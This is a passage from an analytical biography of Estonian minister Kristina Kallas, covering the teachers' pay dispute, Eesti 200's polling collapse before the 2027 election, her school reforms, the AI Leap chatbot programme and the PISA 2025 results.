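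By the end, the two sides were only about €15 a month apart. If €5.7 million paid for a rise of €17 a month, then €10.8 million would have paid for about €32, enough to reach the €1,835 the union had said it would accept. The union's first demand, €1,950, would have cost about €49 million. The teachers got about half the rise in their compromise offer and less than an eighth of the rise they first demanded, but the promise of talks was potentially worth far more than the rise they got.

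Accounts of who paid differ. Voltri said the union had accepted an offer from Eesti 200 and the Social Democrats because Reform was unwilling to settle, and Via Baltica reported Kallas as saying that the money would come from those two parties' ministries. In ERR News' *Government reaches agreement on €5.7 million for teachers' pay rise*, however, she lists cuts at five ministries, two of them run by Reform, and insists that the cuts could not be left to ministers from only some of the parties. The second version is more detailed and probably describes the final arrangement.

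The settlement weakened Kallas's case in one respect, because part of the money came from funds carried over from the previous year, which she had earlier said could not be spent on salaries. This gave Võrklaev some reason to think that more money could be found. But carry-over funds can be spent only once, while a higher minimum salary has to be paid every year. Savings inside one ministry were never going to raise teachers' pay to 120 per cent of the average wage, and if every party had promised that, the whole government had to pay for it.

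The union wanted teachers' minimum salary in 2025 to be at least the national average wage. Kallas said this would cost another €80 million that the state did not have, and Voltri conceded that the rise was out of reach. Via Baltica reported that teachers, whose salaries were at about 94 per cent of the average wage, would get no increase in 2025. Without one, they would fall further behind as other wages grew. In October 2026 members of parliament were still questioning Kallas about teachers' pay.

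### Party leader again

Kallas returned to the leadership of Eesti 200 on 31 August 2024, succeeding Tsahkna. Her biography on the Estonian Government's website still lists her as deputy chair, which is out of date, although the same page includes ministers appointed in 2025.

She has led the party through a collapse in its support. The polling company Norstat put it at 1.3 per cent in early October 2026, its lowest figure for the party until then, according to Daily Baltic's *EKRE gains support as Eesti 200 hits record low* (2026). That was far below the 5 per cent threshold for the next parliamentary election, due on 7 March 2027.

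In mid-October two of the party's members of parliament said it should not run: Toomas Uibo, who leads the parliamentary group, and Kiviberg, the substitute of July 2024. Kiviberg told ERR that it made no sense to "burn money" on a campaign now. He wanted the party to recover, think about its performance and prepare properly for the 2031 election. He still believed in its ideas, and said the question was how well it had put them into practice. According to Daily Baltic's *Kiviberg says Eesti 200 should skip next elections* (2026), he would help as a member of the team if the party decided to run, and he had no plans to join another party's list.

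Kallas's adviser, Daniel Kõiv, left for the Social Democrats that same week, according to *Советник Кристины Каллас переходит из «Ээсти 200» к социал-демократам* (2026) in the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости. Eesti 200 was also discussing a merger with the Greens, but at the weekend its council rejected the merger and confirmed that the party would contest the election. Kallas said that joining forces would have created confusion, according to Деловые ведомости's *«Ээсти 200» и «зеленые» не объединятся. Каллас* (2026). The Greens had won 1 per cent in 2023, so they were unlikely to lift Eesti 200 over the threshold.

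The argument continued after the council's decision, and several members announced that they were leaving the party or politics altogether. Kallas said local branches were looking for new candidates, but that newcomers were reluctant to enter politics in any party. Other parties disagreed when ERR asked them. The Social Democrats' leader, Lauri Läänemets, said that well-known people were joining, and gave Kõiv as an example. Reform's group leader said it had no shortage of candidates either. Both parties are rivals with reason to sound confident, but Reform's answer is harder to dismiss because it was unpopular too. Daily Baltic's *Kallas says parties struggle to recruit new political candidates* (2026) reports the exchange.

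Kallas responded to Uibo and Kiviberg by carrying on with election preparations. "We are preparing for the parliamentary election and putting together our lists," she told ERR on 26 October. The party planned to set up an election council in early December and finish its lists in early January, a few weeks before the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *Kallas says Eesti 200 is preparing for parliamentary election* (2026). It had not yet chosen an advertising agency, and Kallas would not disclose any campaign pledges.

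During these weeks she twice answered parliament's questions as acting prime minister, standing in for Michal, who remained prime minister. Estonian ministers substitute for one another under a standing procedure. In June 2022, for example, Reform ministers took over the duties of dismissed colleagues until a new coalition was ready (Government of Estonia, *Procedure for the substitution of ministers dismissed from office*, 2022). As acting prime minister, Kallas had to answer for the whole government. The questions on 28 October covered energy and police pay as well as higher education (Daily Baltic, *Kallas, Herem and Ligi to answer MPs’ questions in parliament*, 2026). On 11 November they ranged from school meals to corruption risks in defence (Daily Baltic, *Kallas, Vahtras and Taro to face MPs’ questions*, 2026).

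Two weeks later a Norstat poll put Eesti 200 at 0.7 per cent, the party's first result below 1 per cent. Norstat surveyed 4,000 citizens between 26 October and 21 November, so at most about 28 chose the party. The political scientist Martin Mölder estimated that it would win no seats. Daily Baltic's *Social Democrats hit polling record as Estonia 200 falls to 0.7%* (2026) also reports that 64 per cent of respondents thought the government was doing its work badly.

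The government's unpopularity must explain part of Eesti 200's fall, since Reform had also dropped, from 31.2 per cent at the election to 12.5. But it cannot explain all of it, because Reform had kept two-fifths of its share and Eesti 200 only about a twentieth. The Social Democrats, who had governed with both parties until 2025, had meanwhile doubled their share to 18.3 per cent. The poor execution Kiviberg complained about may account for some of the difference. A young party also has fewer habitual voters, and once it is polling well below the 5 per cent threshold, even sympathisers have a reason to vote for someone else.

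## School reforms as minister, 2023–2026

In October 2026 Kallas told the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht (2026) that she had started exactly two reforms: the change to Estonian-language schooling and the duty to stay in education until 18. She was responding to a Centre Party campaign that accused her of constantly starting new ones. She inherited the law on the language change from her predecessor, Tõnis Lukas, so she did not strictly start that reform. Her list also leaves out AI Leap, the programme that brings AI chatbots into upper-secondary schools, which President Alar Karis initiated.

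### The change to Estonian-language schooling

Estonia had been moving its Russian-language schools gradually towards Estonian since 1992, according to a government report to the Council of Europe, and the law of December 2022 set dates for completing the change. Kindergartens and grades 1 and 4 changed over in September 2024. Grades 2 and 5 followed in 2025, and grades 3 and 6 were due in 2026. The change moves up the school with the oldest pupils affected, who were in grade 4 in 2024. It reaches grade 9, the last year of basic school, in 2029, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia schools begin transition to education in Estonian*. Schools have until 2032–33 to change over grade 12, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian parlt passes bill on switching to Estonian language schooling*. The 2030 end date given in official summaries is only the deadline for grade 10.

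The hardest part is finding teachers who speak Estonian well enough. School heads have needed level C1, the second highest of six on the common European scale, since August 2023, and teachers have had to meet the new language requirement since August 2024. Before Kallas became minister, the government had decided to pay teachers more in Ida-Viru County. From September 2023, the minimum salary for those teaching in Estonian there was to be 1.5 times the usual one, or 1.3 times in preschools, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Minister Tõnis Lukas*.

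Kallas has largely kept to the timetable. Her ministry refused to give schools more time, although some staff would have to step down to assistants' posts because their Estonian was not good enough (ERR News, *Ministry will not grant extensions for Estonian-language education switch*). The government also set language requirements for other staff, such as B2 (one step below C1) for kindergarten assistants from September 2026. Kallas argued that the quality of teaching in Estonian depends directly on how well staff know the language (Postimees, *Government changes Estonian language skill requirements for teachers, school heads*).

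She also inherited a budget shortfall. The previous government had set aside €41 million for each year from 2024 to 2026, the same amount as for just the last four months of 2023. Kallas put the shortfall for 2024 alone at €27 million, according to Via Baltica. By the time the change began, the state had planned €221 million for 2024–27, with another €28.6 million from external funds (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Historic moment*).

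Before the 2024 school year, Kallas said that schools had found teachers for all the classes affected, though in some places colleagues had to cover vacancies (ERR News' *Minister*). In a speech reported by NordenBladet, she said that the share of Narva teachers who met the language requirement had risen from 58.5 per cent in 2023 to 81.3 per cent in 2024. Nearly one in five still did not meet it, in a city where children hear little Estonian outside school. Tallinn told 122 teachers to improve their Estonian before the second year of the change, 34 of them to C1, according to Estonia News' *Over 120 Tallinn teachers need to boost their Estonian-language skills*.

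The National Audit Office of Estonia concluded that the change needed "much more resources, central support and active leadership than before". It called for separate help for the weakest schools and thought the ministry might have to intervene in running some of them. More teachers are also needed each September. Tallinn will still allow Russian-language classes in 20 schools in 2026–27, though fewer than half as many as before. The mayor called the decision largely a formality, since the full change will take three more years (Estonia News' *Tallinn to allow Russian-language classes in 20 schools next year*).

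There is no evidence yet on what pupils have learned. Eurydice's *National reforms in general school education*, an official account updated in March 2026, describes training, pay and teaching materials but gives no test results. The first class taught in Estonian since grade 4 will not finish basic school until 2030. Pupils' Estonian was weak before the reform. Lukas wrote that fewer than half of pupils in basic schools teaching in other languages could pass the final Estonian exam at a normal level (Postimees' *Tõnis Lukas*). He was arguing for the law, but there is similar evidence from the vocational centre in Ida-Viru County, whose director said in February 2026 that it had suspended vocational training for a time to concentrate on teaching Estonian. Its students were too old to have gone through the new system, so their weak Estonian is evidence against the old one.

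Nikolai Kunitsõn, a political scientist at Tallinn University, defended a thesis in June 2026 on how young people learn to be active citizens. He concluded that "simply switching schools to Estonian-language teaching" would neither create active citizens nor bridge the divide between Estonians and Russian-speakers, according to Tallinn University's *Doctoral thesis*. Over nine months he ran workshops for Russian-speakers aged 14 to 21 in forum theatre, in which actors perform a real-life problem and anyone in the audience can stop the scene, take over a role and try another solution. The participants became more confident and better at seeing a situation from several sides. The workshops did not test the language of schooling, so they cannot show what the reform will achieve. But changing the language of teaching does not by itself put Estonians and Russian-speakers in the same class, so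 his argument is a serious one for Kallas, who had campaigned for common schools because separate ones kept children apart.

That same month Kallas herself was criticized for speaking Russian. At a graduation ceremony at Kohtla-Järve's upper secondary school, in Ida-Viru County, she spoke in Estonian but ended by thanking the parents in Russian. The school has taught only in Estonian since it opened. Liisi Laanemets, who teaches Estonian there, was so shocked that she forgot what the speech had been about, and asked what message this sent. Lukas said that a minister may speak any language with acquaintances before or after a ceremony, but that an official speech should be in Estonian, especially in that region.

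Kallas replied that she had added just two sentences in Russian, to thank parents and grandparents who had helped their children learn the state language. She thought it right to recognise families who had supported a change that Estonia had put off for more than 30 years, according to BNN's *Igaunijas izglītības ministre šokē skolu un uzrunu absolventiem noslēdz krieviski* (2026). Her critics had a point about the setting, because this school had never needed to change its language. But her Russian remarks praised learning Estonian and were addressed to the older relatives, not the graduates.

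### Education to the age of 18

The requirement to stay in education longer originated in the 2023 coalition talks. The partners did not expect it to raise costs, because upper secondary and vocational schools had room for more students, according to The Baltic Guide. They planned to start with pupils entering grade 9 in 2024. Parliament passed the law in December 2024, and it took effect with those who entered grade 9 in September 2025.

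Pupils could previously leave education after basic school, but now they must continue until they turn 18 or complete an upper secondary or vocational education. About 1,500 young people a year used to end up with only a basic education. Roughly 800 of them never went on, and 700 dropped out later, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Õppimiskohustus tõi sajad noored nähtavale* (2026). The government wants 90 per cent of 20- to 24-year-olds to have at least upper secondary education by 2035, up from 83 per cent in 2022.

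In autumn 2026, the state introduced a preparatory course for students who do not get into an upper secondary or vocational school. It normally lasts a year, but students can leave earlier if they find a place elsewhere. They study in groups of up to 15, and each student gets an individual plan, careers advice and, if needed, Estonian lessons, according to Cedefop (2026), the EU's agency for vocational training. The course is also open to people up to age 26 who are neither working nor studying (Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Reform of the obligation to learn*).

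The first summer went badly. About 80 per cent of the 15,000 school leavers found a place in the main admission round, and some 3,000 had to wait. On 25 August, 1,674 of them still had no confirmed place, according to the state's education register (Õpetajate Leht's *1674 põhikoolilõpetanu õppekoht pole veel teada* (2026)). One girl with an average mark of 4.06 could not enter upper secondary schools that had set a pass mark because she had failed a single final exam. Her mother eventually rang a vocational college herself, and the girl got in on 9 September.

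The next day, 26 August, Kallas predicted that up to 400 pupils could be without a place by 10 September, according to Daily Baltic's *Kallas predicts up to 400 students will lack school places* (2026). On 10 September, she said 480 pupils had no place on record. A later report gave 485. By 27 October the number had fallen to 204, according to Daily Baltic's *Tallinn reports sharp fall in school leavers without study places* (2026).

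Her estimate was therefore about a fifth below the register's figure. But the register also counted people who had gone abroad or whose schools had not yet entered their details, so fewer than 480 were without a place to study. In Tallinn, the register showed 94 in late October, and the city thought about 50 of them were in real difficulty. Nearly 350 of the city's school-leavers had not continued their studies the year before. That is a marked improvement, but the number who drop out during the year will matter as much, and Kallas conceded that the preparatory course might not work for 30 of every 100 students.

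Tallinn was the worst affected. Nearly 27 per cent of the pupils its schools admitted to grade 10 lived outside the city, and its own upper secondary schools had neither the space nor the teachers to add places (Daily Baltic's *575 basic school graduates still lack school places* (2026)). Kallas also pointed to pupils moving in from elsewhere. Tristan Eriste of the school student councils' union blamed the government, which he said had not properly considered how many places each type of school had and had failed to finish the common admissions platform (Daily Baltic's *Student representative rejects forcing youths into unwanted schools* (2026)). This last criticism is hard to answer, because the ministry's own reform plans had included a platform. Instead, schools used several systems, and the state could not see who had applied where or which offers they had accepted.

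All applicants will use one system from spring 2027, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Põhikoolilõpetajate vastuvõtt kolib järgmisel kevadel ühtsesse SAIS-i* (2026). They will rank as many schools as they like between 29 March and 18 May. Most will know their exam results by 12 May, leaving about a week to change their choices. The main round will run from 11 June to 2 July, and the follow-up round will end on 23 August, eight days earlier than in 2026. Schools will be able to give extra points to applicants who rank them higher. This helps schools identify pupils who are keen to come, but it also gives cautious pupils a reason to rank a safe choice above the school they most want.

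The Õpetajate Leht commentary *Õppimiskohustus ei saa teha gümnaasiumist põhikooli parandustöökoda* (2026) accepts the purpose of the law but argues that it comes too late, because pupils start to fall behind long before grade 9 and schools tend to react only once absences and missing work have become critical. Kallas made a similar argument when she rejected keeping pupils in grade 9 for another year, saying that a school that has not supported a child properly in nine years will not put that right in a tenth.

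### AI Leap

Karis announced AI Leap on 25 February 2025. His digital council had developed it with Kallas's ministry and several entrepreneurs, including Taavet Hinrikus and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025). They modelled it on Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s.

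A foundation created by the state and private companies runs the programme, and each side pays half the cost (GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*). *Estonia expands AI in schools with ChatGPT Edu rollout* gives a budget of €3.2 million for the first year and €6 million for 2026. Schools choose whether to join. Their heads are responsible for the results, and nine regional managers coordinate training and meetings, according to Euronews (2026).

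The organisers negotiated with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and planned to test ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in summer 2025 (AI Leap's *For whom and when*). The programme now centres on a learning application for pupils, which AI Leap developed with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. The application is meant to make pupils think before they get an answer. When a pupil asks about the chemical properties of metals, for example, it responds with questions about what they already know and whether they can think of an example (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). The weakness of this design is that pupils can still get an immediate answer from an ordinary chatbot.

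About 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers took part in the programme in 2025–26. The original plan was for 3,000 teachers. For 2026–27 the ministry planned to add 38,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers, from vocational schools and the new grade 10. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, said in September 2026 that he knew of no vocational school that did not want to join (Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026)).

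At the launch, Kallas justified the programme mainly on economic grounds, saying that Estonia's competitiveness depended on how well it prepared young people for the age of AI. She also promised to invest heavily in teacher training so that AI would support learning as well as growth, and said that well-prepared teachers would be able to use it "smartly in schools". In her statement, she did not discuss the wider risks of AI or set limits on what pupils should use a chatbot for.

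Most findings so far concern use. In spring 2026, AI Leap surveyed nearly 800 teachers in its training programme, and 95 per cent had used AI in their work. Most used ChatGPT, and a third used Gemini. In an earlier study, 47 per cent of teachers had never used AI at work, while 90 per cent of upper secondary pupils had already used it for learning by early 2024 (Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026)). Teachers seem to have been catching up, but the two surveys are not directly comparable because teachers in an AI training programme are more likely than others to use AI.

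Use also varies widely between schools. A participant in AI Leap's student programme, who initially distrusted AI, interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools between February and April 2026. At some of the schools, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password (Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026)). AI Leap and two youth organisations also held discussions with 950 pupils at 18 schools. Pupils most often said that AI could not replace teachers and classmates, and they wanted clear rules for using it (Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026)).

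None of this shows whether pupils learn more with the application than without it. OpenAI has worked with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group to develop a way to track learning over time, because existing studies are mostly based on single exams (TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*). Following the same pupils for longer is the right approach. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in the result, so it will matter whether the universities can publish unfavourable findings.

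The most thorough criticism came from a study the foundation itself had commissioned. Between January and June 2026, a group led by the University of Tartu's ethics centre examined the programme and identified 12 risks, which AI Leap lists on its website. These were possible harms that the group had not observed. Pupils might cheat more, teachers might lose some of their authority over lessons or tire of constant change, and young people might withdraw from human contact. Several risks come from relying on a foreign company, which could raise its prices, suffer a breakdown or spread values at odds with Estonia's. The group also warned that a domestic replacement might be worse and less secure. Its main conclusion was that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals guide the technology.

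### The PISA results of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Estonia received its results from PISA 2025, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Among OECD countries, only Japan and South Korea did better overall (Daily Baltic's *Estonia ranks among PISA leaders despite falling reading skills* (2026)). Within the EU, Estonia came first in mathematics, science and a new test of computational problem-solving, according to Потерянко in *Учителей не хватает, но дети хотят учиться*.

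Reading was the weak spot, although Estonia shared first place in Europe with Ireland. Almost 21 per cent of boys had very weak reading skills, up from 14 per cent in 2015. Among girls the share had doubled from nearly 7 per cent, as Maie Kitsing points out in Õpetajate Leht's *Aeg on PISA tulemustesse sügavamalt kaevuda* (2026). Scores had fallen in most countries over the decade, and Estonia's had fallen less steeply than others', so its high rank partly reflects worse results elsewhere.

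In an interview with the Romanian site HotNews the next day, Kallas attributed Estonia's attitude to education to everyone's persistent effort and did not credit her own reforms. The headline gives her motto as aiming high and working hard (Tepșanu's *Ministra Educației din țara europeană pe locul 1 la recentele teste PISA* (2026)). This is a plausible account of a school culture, but it does not explain why reading got worse.

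The results could not have reflected the three reforms. Most of the Estonian pupils tested in 2025 were in grade 9, which the language change will not reach until 2029. The duty to stay in education applies to a later year group and mainly affects what happens after basic school. AI Leap started in September 2025 with grades 10 and 11. Kallas told Õpetajate Leht that the language change and the longer duty to study would start to affect Estonian education in ten years.
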